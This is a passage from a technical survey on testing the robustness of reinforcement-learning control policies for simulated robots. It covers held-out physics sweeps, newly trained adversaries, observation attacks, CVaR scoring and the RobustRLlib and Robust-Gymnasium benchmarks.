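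The robust policies outperformed the standard ones on all nine tasks. The soft-robust policies beat the standard ones on every task except the running Cheetah, but did not beat the robust ones. Training the standard policies for three times as many episodes did not close the gap and sometimes made them worse, so the robust method's larger number of simulated states does not fully explain its advantage.

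The tests differ greatly in how far they go beyond training. The Walker's shortest test thigh is 40% longer than its longest training thigh, but two of the three test poles for Cartpole Swingup have lengths between those used in training. For Cartpole Balance, the main text gives test lengths of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres, which differ from those in the appendix and would include one of the training values. An average over the nine tasks would mix these cases, as the Hopper average mixed two kinds of friction.

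The choice of nominal body also affects the size of the gains. Mankowitz and colleagues used the smallest perturbation in the training set as the nominal value, partly to highlight how well robust policies cope with increasingly large changes. When they moved the nominal value closer to the test values, the standard policies improved. All three methods then performed about equally well on Cartpole Balance, but on the pendulum the robust policy kept a clear lead when the middle training value was nominal.

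Another of their experiments shows how much performance depends on the training values. On the pendulum task, they kept the test values at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 and replaced the largest training value, 1.2, with 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0. Performance improved as the training values approached the test values. With 2.0 in the set, all three test values lay inside the training range, so the test no longer measured extrapolation. On Cartpole Balance, performance dropped when the largest training length rose to 3.5 metres, much longer than the test poles. Training for a condition much worse than the real one can therefore reduce performance in the real one.

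Researchers often choose both the training and the test values by hand, as Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the test values are kept out of training, a researcher who knows them can choose training values nearby. Having different people choose the training and test sets would be stricter.

They also compared their worst-case method with domain randomization on two tasks, and the worst-case method did significantly better. But the domain randomization used only the same three bodies instead of sampling from a continuous range. This made the comparison fair, in that both methods had the same information, but it also made domain randomization a weaker competitor than it usually is.

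### Interpolation and extrapolation

Packer and colleagues covered more conditions by drawing new parameters for each of 1,000 test episodes. Besides the Hopper and the HalfCheetah, they used four simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole or driving a car up a hill. As with the Hopper earlier, each task had a default version, a random version (inside the training range) and an extreme version (outside it). They paired each training version with each test version, which gives nine scenarios.

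They chose settings only by success on the version used for training, so the extreme version was properly held out for policies trained on the default or random versions. They also repeated the whole search for settings five times with different seeds. The spread they report therefore includes the luck in choosing settings, which a single-seed search can't show.

EPOpt, one of the specialised methods, trained in this study on all episodes at first and then on only the worst 10%. The success rates below are averages over the six tasks for methods using a simple network without memory. *Interpolation* means training and testing on the random version. The *extrapolation* score combines the three scenarios described earlier, in which the training and test versions differ.

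| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

A2C, another standard learning algorithm, had the highest extrapolation score, although EPOpt with PPO was better at interpolation. A researcher who chose between them by their success on familiar ranges would pick the one that scored lower on unfamiliar ranges, but the 4.4-point extrapolation gap is only about 1.6 standard errors.

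EPOpt clearly improved PPO's average, but only through gains on the Hopper, the HalfCheetah and the pendulum. It made PPO worse on the other three tasks, and with A2C it usually failed to learn even the default task. RL², another specialised method, gives the network a memory so that it can adapt to the current body. Its better version reached only 46.3% on interpolation and 33.5% on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms trained on varied conditions generalised better overall than the specialised methods. They did not test RARL or any other method with a learned disturbance adversary, so their conclusion does not directly extend to such methods.

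The absolute scores depend partly on the test design. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. Low extrapolation scores are therefore expected, and narrower ranges would have raised them. Comparisons between methods on the same ranges are more informative.

Even the extreme version changes only quantities that also vary in the random version. *EPOpt* (2016), which introduced the method, also tested Hopper and HalfCheetah policies on robots that differed in parameters that were fixed during training. For instance, a policy trained with many torso masses but only one joint damping would have to cope with a different damping. This tests whether training on one kind of variation helps with another, which testing on a wider range of torso masses cannot show.

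## New adversaries trained against the finished policy

A fixed list of test conditions can miss a weakness that only one policy has. To look for such weaknesses, a tester can train a new adversary against the finished policy. Over many episodes, the adversary might learn to lift the Hopper's foot just before landing because the Hopper falls whenever this happens under that policy.

### The procedure

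The tester first freezes the policy's weights. The policy then turns states into torques by a fixed rule, so it acts as part of the simulator when the adversary is trained. Finding the worst adversary becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the policy's reward negated. This is easier than the adversary's problem during RARL training, where the policy keeps changing and a push that worked in one iteration may be useless in the next.

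Before training starts, the tester states what the adversary observes, where it can push, its force cap and its training budget. For the Hopper, this might be a force of up to 5 newtons on the foot and 2 million simulated steps. The adversary's network starts from random weights. Starting from the adversary that the policy trained with would save time, but the policy has already learned to cope with it, and further training may only find similar pushes.

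One training run isn't enough, because reinforcement learning often fails for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy under test, such as a poor learning rate. The tester repeats the training with several seeds and settings, measures the policy's average return against each adversary, and picks the adversary that gives the lowest. The lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low, as with the worst cell of a sweep, so the tester should run that adversary on a new set of episodes to get the final figure. If the claim is about a training method, the tester has to do all of this separately for policies trained from several seeds.

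### Upper bounds and proofs

Let $P$ be the set of all adversaries that respect the cap, and $p_1, \dots, p_m$ the ones that the tester has trained. Then

$$\min_{p \in P} J(\pi, p) \;\le\; \min_{1 \le i \le m} J(\pi, p_i).$$

The return a policy earns against a newly trained adversary is an upper bound on its true worst-case return. A better search for adversaries can only lower this bound. If the search is weak, the bound stays high and the policy looks more robust than it is.

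The test can therefore refute a claim but can't confirm one. If a Hopper policy is claimed to earn a return of at least 2,500 against every push of up to 5 newtons, one adversary that holds it to 1,800 disproves the claim, but a thousand that leave it above 2,500 don't prove it. The test can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose the lowest returns found are 2,000 for policy A and 1,500 for policy B, but the true worst-case returns are 500 and 1,400. The test would rank A first because the adversaries trained against A happened to learn badly.

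Some failed searches are easy to detect. Applying no force is always within the cap, so a search has failed if its adversary leaves the return above the unperturbed level. A 10-newton cap allows every push that a 5-newton cap allows, so the true worst-case return can't rise with the cap. If the measured worst-case return rises, the search at the higher cap missed a more damaging adversary. A tester can also try adversaries trained against other policies. If one of them does more damage than the adversaries trained against this policy, the search was incomplete.

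A lower bound requires a proof that covers every adversary in the set. For the cart on its track, a short calculation gave the exact worst case. For neural network policies the available proofs are much weaker. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* derives one for an attacker that slightly alters the policy's observations:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(s)\big].$$

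Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy's behavior under the strongest attacker, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. $J$ is a discounted return, which weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. $D(s)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities in state $s$. The average is over the states the policy visits without an attacker.

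With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, the right side is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$ times the average of $D$, while the largest possible discounted return is only $100\,R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, the bound guarantees a positive return only when the average of $D$ is below 0.005. A policy whose action probabilities the attacker can shift by one percentage point on average may still be very robust, but the bound doesn't rule out the loss of its whole return.

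### RARL's first version of the test

Pinto and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2017. They froze each trained policy, trained an adversary to disturb it, and measured the return with that adversary present. They did this for policies from many seeds, with and without RARL, and plotted the returns from lowest to highest, so the plots include failed training runs as well as the best ones. The RARL policies did better than the baseline policies. Pinto and colleagues attribute this to the RARL policies having trained with similar adversaries.

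This rules out that RARL's policies could handle only the adversary they had trained with. But the baseline policies were trained without an adversary, so beating them was a modest achievement. RARL's policies may still have been quite easy to exploit, though less so than the baseline policies. The plots give an upper bound on each policy's worst-case performance, but the test doesn't show how far below that bound the true worst case lies.

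### Swapping adversaries between seeds

Reusing existing adversaries takes less compute than training new ones. In adversarial training, every seed produces a protagonist and an adversary, so a tester can pair each protagonist with the adversaries from the other seeds. Ten seeds give 90 such pairs.

Vinitsky and colleagues did this with their torque-altering adversaries and showed the results as a grid that pairs each seed's policy with each seed's adversary, with 20 trials in each cell. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. For policies trained against a single adversary, returns were high on the diagonal and very low almost everywhere else. A researcher would see only the diagonal returns at the end of training, so the problem didn't show up in the training curve. A policy can learn to cancel one known adversary's pushes, as in the earlier example of the robot leaning into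 the wind, but that skill is of no use against a different adversary.

The adversaries from other seeds all had the same strength limit, so a true max-min policy would have been robust to them. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that training against one adversary had reached a poor local optimum.

Policies trained against three adversaries generally kept their returns after the swap. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the adversaries were weaker. That is plausible, since the three had to share the training that a single adversary would have received. As evidence against this explanation, the researchers cite these policies' better results under changed friction and mass. This evidence is indirect, and on the Hopper it came mostly from tests with low foot friction.

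Averaging also hides the lowest return, which is the figure that matters for a worst-case claim. Each cell in the three-adversary grid is the mean over all three adversaries from one seed, so returns of 3,000, 3,000 and 600 would appear as 2,200.

An adversary swapped in from another policy's training is an easier test than a new adversary trained against the finished policy, because it learned to exploit the other policy's weaknesses. Passing the swap test is therefore only mildly encouraging, although failing it is conclusive evidence that the policy isn't robust. To find out whether training with three adversaries produces a more robust policy, a tester could freeze the policies being compared and train new adversaries against each with the same budget.

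In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied games between two simulated robots. They froze one player and trained an opponent that beat it, then trained the losing player further until it could handle that opponent. When they froze the improved player and repeated the attack, they found another opponent that beat it. An opponent with a whole body is a different threat from a capped force on the foot, but in both cases a policy's success against the adversary used to repair it is weak evidence that it will withstand a new one.

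### Adversarial scores for UACER and RACER

Wu and colleagues evaluated their two recent methods against newly trained adversaries as well as with sweeps. For UACER, published in December 2025, they trained five seeds per method for 200 alternating iterations. They then froze each protagonist, trained an adversary to minimise its return, and measured the return against that adversary. The adversary could push the Hopper's foot and torso, the Walker's feet, the Cheetah's feet and torso, or the pole on the cart.

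Besides RARL and QARL, the comparison includes MixedNE-LD, which adds noise to the training updates to escape poor solutions, and CAT, which raises the adversary's strength on a hand-designed schedule. The policy earns between 0 and 1 point per step and an episode lasts 500 steps, so the maximum return is 500.

| Method | Cartpole-Swingup | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
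| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 42 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
| CAT | 0 ± 0 | 229 ± 24 | 10 ± 10 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

The paper labels the figures after the ± signs as standard errors, which can't be right for Cartpole-Swingup. QARL's five returns there lie between 0 and 500 with a mean of 111, so their standard deviation is at most about 219 and their standard error at most 98, but the paper reports 189. In the RACER paper, Wu and colleagues print identical rows for the older methods on Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run and call the spread a standard deviation. If the figures are standard deviations, UACER leads the next best method by about 84 on Walker-Run (standard error 23) and 81 on Hopper-Hop (standard error 10). Both leads are clear, but the lead of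 20 on Cheetah-Run could easily be chance.

RACER followed in September 2026 with the same protocol and a partly different set of four tasks. It had the highest return on every task, but its lead over the next-best adversarially trained method was always less than two standard errors. On Hopper-Stand, for example, it scored 190 against RARL's 153, with a standard error of about 99 on the difference. RACER's table leaves out UACER, which has higher published scores on both tasks that the two papers share, with 342 against RACER's 300 on Walker-Run and 313 against 310 on Cheetah-Run.

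Neither paper attacks a policy that was trained without an adversary. For UACER, Wu and colleagues omit SAC because it has no adversarial component, but the test needs only a frozen policy. Pinto and colleagues had already attacked their baseline in 2017. The RACER paper includes SAC, but reports its returns without an adversary. On Walker-Run, SAC earned 261 under those conditions, while UACER earned 342 under attack, so some of UACER's advantage must come from learning to run better rather than from resisting attacks.

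The RACER results also suggest that the trained adversaries weren't very dangerous. The paper gives average returns over its sweep of changed physics, and these are lower than the returns against the supposedly worst adversary:

| Task | QARL, sweep average | QARL, final adversary | RACER, sweep average | RACER, final adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 214 | 254 | 264 | 300 |
| Hopper-Stand | 93 | 145 | 132 | 190 |
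| Cheetah-Run | 233 | 293 | 241 | 310 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 295 | 498 | 301 | 499 |

On every task, an average change in friction, mass or damping lowered the policy's score more than an adversary trained to make it fail. On Cartpole-Balance, the adversary lowered it by less than two points out of 500. Either the force caps were low or the adversaries had learned poorly, and the results don't show which. The caps were certainly set cautiously. In the UACER paper, Wu and colleagues explain that they limited the force in each task to keep the policy from collapsing during training, and a cap chosen for that purpose may be too low for a test.

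Two details of the protocol make the scores harder to interpret. Neither paper gives the final adversary's training budget, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was. Both also use the word "continue" for training or optimising an adversary after the protagonist is frozen, which could mean that the adversary starts from the weights it had when the protagonist was frozen.

The comparison with CAT and MixedNE-LD may not be fair either. During training, their adversaries altered the protagonist's commands instead of applying forces to the body. If the final adversaries did the same, these two older methods were tested differently from RACER. A fair comparison would give every frozen policy an adversary with the same powers.

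### Attacks on what the policy observes

The most thorough adversary searches come from a neighbouring problem, in which the attacker alters the policy's observations instead of applying a force to the robot. Such an attack might shift each of the Hopper's 11 readings by up to 0.075. When a force moves the robot, by contrast, the policy still receives a correct reading of where it is. A good score against one kind of attack is no evidence about the other, but the experience of searching for strong adversaries carries over to forces.

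*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacks developed. Early attacks sought a small input change that would alter the network's output as much as possible at that moment. The natural defence was to make the policy smooth, so that similar observations always lead to similar commands. But these attacks ignored long-term consequences. A large change in torque may be harmless in mid-hop, while a tiny one just before landing may cause a fall a second later. As a result, Nakanishi and colleagues write, the early defences were "not robust enough against stronger attacks".

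Those stronger attacks were trained by reinforcement learning. SA-RL, from 2021, freezes the policy and trains an attacker whose actions are the changes to the observations, so on the Hopper it chooses 11 numbers at every step. PA-AD, from 2022, has two steps. A learned component first picks the most harmful command, which takes only three numbers on the Hopper. A calculation using the policy's own network then finds a small change in the observations that pushes the policy towards that command. Each attack came with a defence that alternates between training the policy and training the attacker, much as RARL does.

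The history repeated itself with these defences, as a much larger search showed in September 2026.

### Thousands of attackers

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, asked how much the result of such a test depends on the attacker's training settings. For the PA-AD attack, they combined six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for its critic, two activation functions, three levels of encouragement for random exploration and two limits on the size of each update. They trained an attacker with each of the 432 resulting combinations against six defences.

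For each defence, Andam and colleagues listed the 5% of settings that did the most damage, about 22 of the 432, and compared the lists between defences. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, lists that share half their entries score a third, and random lists would score about 0.03. They describe the similarity as low and conclude that the best settings against one defence don't transfer to another.

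The common shortcut of tuning an attacker on an old method and reusing the settings on a new one can therefore make the new method look more robust than it is, because the attacker may be weak against it. Testing a few dozen settings only partly solves this. A random selection of 30 out of 432 settings has about an 80% chance of including at least one of the strongest 22, but only a 25% chance of including at least one of the strongest four. According to Andam and colleagues, earlier studies used, for example, 30, 50 or 216 attackers and often didn't report which settings they had tried.

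In the final test, every method faced 2,328 attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD (the 432 settings with three seeds each), 600 from SA-RL, and 432 from Robust SARSA. Robust SARSA learns to estimate the long-term value of each command and steers the policy towards low-value ones. Each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, as long as the policies did, so the whole set used around 2,000 times as much simulated experience as training one policy.

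The table gives the unperturbed return and the lowest return under any attacker. SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR-RL add a penalty during training instead of using a learned attacker. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the policy and training an attacker, using SA-RL and PA-AD respectively. Advis is Andam and colleagues' own method, which estimates the effect of an attack from ordinary training episodes.

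| Method | HalfCheetah, unperturbed | HalfCheetah, lowest | Hopper, unperturbed | Hopper, lowest | Walker, unperturbed | Walker, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
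| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

SA-ATLA's result on the HalfCheetah is the most striking. Its policies had trained against SA-RL attackers, yet a new SA-RL attacker cut their return from 5,401 to 343. Vinitsky and colleagues found the same failure by swapping adversaries, though with a quite different kind of perturbation. Policies trained without a learned attacker, such as SA-Reg's and Radial's, did far better on this robot.

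Trying many settings of one attack doesn't make up for leaving out another. On the Walker, the lowest return of PA-ATLA's policies was 4,701 under the 600 SA-RL attackers and 3,737 under the 1,296 PA-AD attackers. Robust SARSA lowered it to 1,624 with only 432 attackers. A tester who ran only the first two attacks would have used nearly 1,900 attackers and still overstated the worst-case return by more than 2,100 points. A fourth kind of attack might lower the return further.

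The figures favour Advis somewhat. Andam and colleagues used the full set of attackers both to choose each method's training settings and to produce the final scores, so the attackers were not held out. They had at least 90 combinations of settings to choose from for Advis, compared with at most 72 each for SA-Reg and Radial. With three training seeds, Advis's 83-point lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is too small to be good evidence of a difference between them.

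The older methods may also be stronger in their published form. Andam and colleagues rewrote them all in a new code library and tested each separately, whereas earlier work often combined them with SA-Reg's penalty.

One method's lead over another can also depend on the size of the attack. Under Robust SARSA attacks on the Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 640 points when the attacker could shift each reading by up to 0.05, by 250 at 0.075 and by 37 at 0.1. Results at several caps are more useful than a result at one, because they show whether a method is better at all of them or only near the attack size used in its training.

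### CVaR over attackers

Testing against thousands of attackers again requires choosing a summary score. In an example from Andam and colleagues with five policies and 432 attackers, the mean and the median both ranked first a policy that did well against most attackers but failed catastrophically against a few, even though another policy never collapsed. They therefore report the minimum return and the CVaR, which here is the average return under the most damaging 1% to 10% of attackers.

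On the HalfCheetah and the Hopper, Advis had the highest CVaR over that whole range. On the Walker, it had a higher CVaR than SA-Reg when the average covered up to the worst 2% of attackers, but a lower one when the average covered more. Andam and colleagues suggest that someone who can tolerate rare failures might reasonably prefer SA-Reg.

CVaR over attackers needs careful interpretation, because a list of attacker settings isn't a sample of the situations the robot will meet. Many settings produce weak attackers only because the learning rate was wrong. If a tester doubles the list by adding settings whose attackers never learn anything, the worst 2% of the new list contains the same attackers as the worst 4% of the old one, so the 2% CVaR goes up although the policy hasn't changed. A real opponent would also use the strongest attack available instead of drawing one at random. CVaR is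 still useful because it is less noisy than the minimum and shows whether a low score depends on a single lucky attacker, but the minimum is the tightest available upper bound on the worst-case return.

### What the search costs

Testing the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or nearly 1,400 per method, not counting the tests used to choose settings. Few research groups can run that much testing for every new method.

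Andam and colleagues tested whether a smaller random search could replace the full grid. They drew 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings for Robust SARSA attackers against PA-ATLA's policies. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the larger ones came close. Although this evidence covers only one attack on one defence, a few dozen random settings for each of several kinds of attack may be a sensible compromise, provided that the tester draws new settings for every policy and reports how many.

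A tester can also train attackers in stages, doubling their number each time. If the policy's lowest return is still dropping with each doubling, the search has not finished. If it has levelled off, further search of the same kind will probably not lower it much, although a different kind of attack might.

### When no policy could succeed

A strong enough adversary can defeat any policy. If it is allowed to push the Hopper's foot with 500 newtons, the Hopper falls immediately under every policy, and the test is no use for comparing them.

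*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, uses the example of a narrow bridge to show the problem with setting one cap on distortion for a whole episode. In open terrain, an attacker can distort the observations heavily and a good policy will still recover. The same distortion on the bridge makes crossing nearly impossible. If another route is only slightly worse, a robust policy should take it, and a low score is fair for a policy that falls off the bridge. If the bridge is the only way across, we learn nothing about the policy from the fall. A single cap can't account for these differences, so it will be too weak in the open, too strong on the bridge, or both.

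The paper's answer is to limit the damage that an attack does to the best achievable return, instead of limiting the attack's size alone. Let $Q^{*}(s,a)$ be the highest return that any policy could earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack. Let $Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a)$ be the highest return under attack $\xi$, for a policy that has adapted to it, and $Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the same under the strongest attack in the permitted set. An attack preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward if

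$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose a policy could earn 3,600 from some state without an attack and 600 under the strongest one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, an attack is allowed only if an adapted policy could still earn 2,400. This limits the attacker to small distortions on the bridge but allows large ones in open terrain.

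Nobody knows these best achievable returns for a neural network policy on a simulated robot, so the method estimates them. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the policy and trains a network to predict the copy's return for each attack size. At every step it searches 40 sizes for the largest one that meets the condition. In experiments on the HalfCheetah with attacks on observations, policies trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well over a wide range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. They did better than policies trained with attacks of one fixed size or of random sizes, and kept a higher unperturbed return.

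This is a promising way to train, but its answer to the objection to testing is still theoretical, because the experiments cover one robot and three seeds, and none used forces. If the method were used as a test, errors in its estimates would also affect the results. If the copy of the policy can't cope with an attack, the method may classify the attack as too strong, even though a better policy could handle it. The evaluation would then miss weaknesses it should find.

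When an adversary defeats the policy, a more direct way to check whether the task was still possible is to freeze the adversary and train a new policy against it. If the new policy earns a high return, the task was possible under that attack. A failure is inconclusive, because the new policy may just have trained badly.

A new policy that succeeds has to handle only one known adversary and, as with the cart, can learn to cancel that adversary's pushes. The tested policy had to prepare for every permitted push, so it may score lower than this specialist without having any avoidable weakness. The gap between their scores is the most that better training could gain against that adversary, assuming the specialist has found the best response.

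## Kinds of perturbation absent from training

A newly trained adversary can exploit only the weaknesses that its permitted perturbations trigger. If it can only push the Hopper's foot, then however long it trains, it won't reveal that the policy falls when motor commands arrive late or a joint sensor has a constant error. To find such failures, a tester has to vary something that stayed fixed during training.

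### What RobustRLlib perturbs

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 17 robust training methods and six standard ones. It covers more kinds of perturbation than any of the six libraries and benchmarks they compare it with. They classify perturbations by where they enter the control loop:

| Where it enters | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | Gravity, body shape, friction, motor strength, wind, pushes |
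| Observations | Sensor noise, constant offsets, deliberate attacks |
| Actions | Noise in the commands, offsets, an adversary that opposes each command |
| Reward | Noisy, biased or late rewards |
| Timing | Old observations, late commands, an irregular control rate |
| Appearance and task | Lighting, colour, blur, a moved object or goal |

Chen and colleagues train each method in its usual way with five seeds, then freeze the policies and run each for 20 episodes per condition. A frozen policy no longer uses reward, so they corrupt the reward during training instead and test the resulting policy in the nominal simulator. The reward test therefore measures whether a method can learn from corrupted rewards rather than whether a trained policy can handle a changed environment.

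The benchmark has 273 test conditions, but they are less varied than the six categories suggest. The main group of 220 changes one quantity at a time on nine tasks, including the Hopper, a car race and two mazes. According to the published list, 212 of these change the physics, and in the other eight an adversary alters the commands in a maze.

Another 44 conditions, all on the Hopper, cover the other kinds. They are 22 settings, each used once for *online* methods, which learn by interacting with a simulator as RARL does, and once for *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Physics, observations, actions and timing have five settings each, and the other two concern the reward. The last nine conditions belong to two scenarios with several kinds of perturbation. Seven apply one kind at a time, and only two apply all the kinds together. Most of the evidence about sensor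 errors and delays therefore comes from one robot, the one-legged Hopper.

To compare tasks, Chen and colleagues convert each average return $R$ to a score,

$$S = 100\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

On the Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert one. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode would get a normalized score of about 31.

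### What was new to which method

During training, RARL's adversary pushed the Hopper's foot with up to 5 newtons but did not change gravity, body shape or motor strength, so RARL's policy was tested on kinds of perturbation absent from its training. Domain randomization varied the same three quantities during training, from 0.9 to 1.1 times their normal values. The main tests multiply them by 0.9 and 1.1, then by 0.8 and 1.2, and so on out to 0.6 and 1.4. The mildest level is at the edge of domain randomization's training range, and the other three are outside it.

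A third method, ATLA-SA, trains against a learned attacker that alters its observations, as SA-ATLA does. It adds a penalty that keeps the policy smooth and a memory of the last 100 steps. This table compares what was new to each of the three on the Hopper:

| Test | RARL | Domain randomization | ATLA-SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, body shape or motor strength changed by 10% | New kind | Edge of training range | New kind |
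| The same, changed by 20–40% | New kind | Familiar kind, outside range | New kind |
| 60-newton push on the torso | Familiar kind, but stronger and elsewhere | New kind | New kind |
| Noise in or attacks on observations | New kind | New kind | Familiar kind |
| Altered commands | New kind | New kind | New kind |
| Delays | New kind | New kind | New kind |

A single ranking of these methods would combine results on perturbations that differ greatly in how new they are to each method. If domain randomization beats RARL when gravity changes by 10%, that mostly shows the benefit of training with varied gravity. A comparison under delays is fairer because none of the three methods trained with delays.

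### Results by kind of perturbation

Among the online methods tested on the Hopper, domain randomization, built on the maximum-entropy algorithm SAC, did best under changed physics and late commands, while ATLA-SA did best under altered observations and commands. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of perturbation a method is designed for doesn't reliably predict the kind it handles best. They found no consistent leader among the offline methods either.

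The kind of perturbation a method was designed for helped predict where it would perform best. Each of the two winners led on the kind it was designed for, but also on a kind it had never trained with. RARL, which also targets changed physics, led on none of the four kinds.

The training runs differ too much to show that the two surprising wins come from robustness carrying over from one kind of perturbation to another. ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for RARL and 1 million for domain randomization. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept ATLA-SA's published settings, but the longer training could account for part of the lead. ATLA-SA's policy also had a memory of the last 100 steps, which RARL's lacked, and this could account for part of the lead too. The memory might let the policy detect and correct a constant error, such as the 0.05 that one of the command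 tests adds to every motor's command.

Domain randomization's lead may also reflect its learning algorithm, since it used SAC while the two versions of RARL used PPO and TRPO. Chen and colleagues found that SAC-type methods generally scored higher than PPO-type methods on the legged robots, whether or not they were designed to be robust.

The choice of physics tests also favoured domain randomization, which trains policies with weaker and stronger motors. Three of the five Hopper tests change motor strength: one sets it to 0.8 times normal, one lowers it gradually to that level, and one cycles it between 0.8 and 1.2. Of the other two, one is a push, the kind of test closest to RARL's training, and the other adds random noise to the robot's motion. A different method might have won if four of the tests had been pushes and only one had weakened the motor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that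 the ranking depends on the task and the specific perturbations.

Chen and colleagues show RARL's individual results only in charts, and their group averages combine RARL with domain randomization. Robust methods as a group scored higher than standard ones at every severity level in the main tests, but this doesn't show how much RARL contributed.

Comparing PPO with RARL built on PPO, under each kind of perturbation, would be the most informative test of RARL's premise. Knowing that neither version of RARL ranked first doesn't show whether RARL does better or worse than plain PPO. In the cart example, the policy that best resisted pushes failed under a one-step delay, while a gentler policy did not. If the same happens on the Hopper, RARL should do worse than plain PPO when commands arrive late, even if it does better when gravity changes.

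### Several perturbations at once

A real robot may have a heavier torso, noisier motors and slower electronics than the simulated one, all at once. For the Hopper, Chen and colleagues combined several perturbations, using ranges from OmniH2O, a system for operating humanoid robots remotely. In each episode, friction was between 0.38 and 1.06 times normal, body-part masses between 0.81 and 1.17 times, and motor strength between 0.84 and 1.14 times. Commands arrived one or two steps late with random noise added, and every five seconds a force of 119 newtons pushed the torso for 80 milliseconds.

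The second task was to push an object to a goal with a seven-jointed arm. Its ranges came from Peng and colleagues' work on domain randomization, and it also included sensor noise, an irregular control rate and a goal moved by 25 centimetres.

The main comparison uses the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which trains the policy to respond similarly to similar states. Combining the perturbations reduced scores more than any one alone, and both methods fell below half their nominal score. Changed physics was the most harmful single perturbation on both tasks. On the Hopper, delays were the second most harmful and reduced the score by about two thirds. A policy with a nominal score of 100 would then have a return of about 1,060, roughly what it would earn by hopping normally and falling after 2.6 seconds. On the arm, moving the goal reduced the score by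 about a quarter.

These results count against deploying such policies, but they are weak evidence about whether perturbations make each other worse. On the Hopper, delays alone cut the score to less than half. Suppose delays leave 33% of the score and changed physics leaves 30%. If the two effects simply multiply, the combination would leave about 10%. A score of 2% would therefore mean that the perturbations interact. A tester needs a prediction like this before using the combined score to judge interaction.

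Some of the arm's ranges are also extreme. Joint damping, the resistance of the joints to motion, runs from 0.02 to 1,800 times normal, and at the upper end the arm can probably hardly move under any policy. Part of the loss may therefore reflect conditions in which no policy could do well. Peng and colleagues used wide ranges in training, so their policy could learn to handle them, whereas the frozen policies here were first exposed to them in the test.

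### Robust-Gymnasium

An earlier benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, can also alter observations, actions and physics. Gu and colleagues built it in 2025 from more than 60 tasks, including ones for legged robots, robot arms and teams of robots. A tester picks a task, what to perturb, and whether the perturbation comes from random noise, an adversary, a change to the robot's body or a change in its surroundings. Perturbations can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals.

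The tester decides whether perturbations occur during both training and testing or only during testing. Gu and colleagues tested both cases using ordinary PPO on the HalfCheetah, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. PPO's performance dropped quickly as the noise increased, particularly when the policy had trained without it. A policy can learn to rely less on small differences between sensor readings if it trains with noisy sensors, but not if the noise first appears after training.

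For methods designed to be robust, however, Gu and colleagues published results only with perturbations present in training. One method, OMPO, lost much of its performance on the Ant when gravity and wind varied. The published formula varies gravity between its normal value and twice that, with an average of 1.5 times normal, so the drop may come partly from carrying a heavier body and not only from adapting to change. On robot arm tasks, where, for example, a door handle's height varied with the door's distance, a method called RSC learned more steadily than two others. These are useful comparisons of how methods learn under disturbance, but none is a held-out test. Gu and colleagues did not run RARL, and the experiments with single robots used three seeds.

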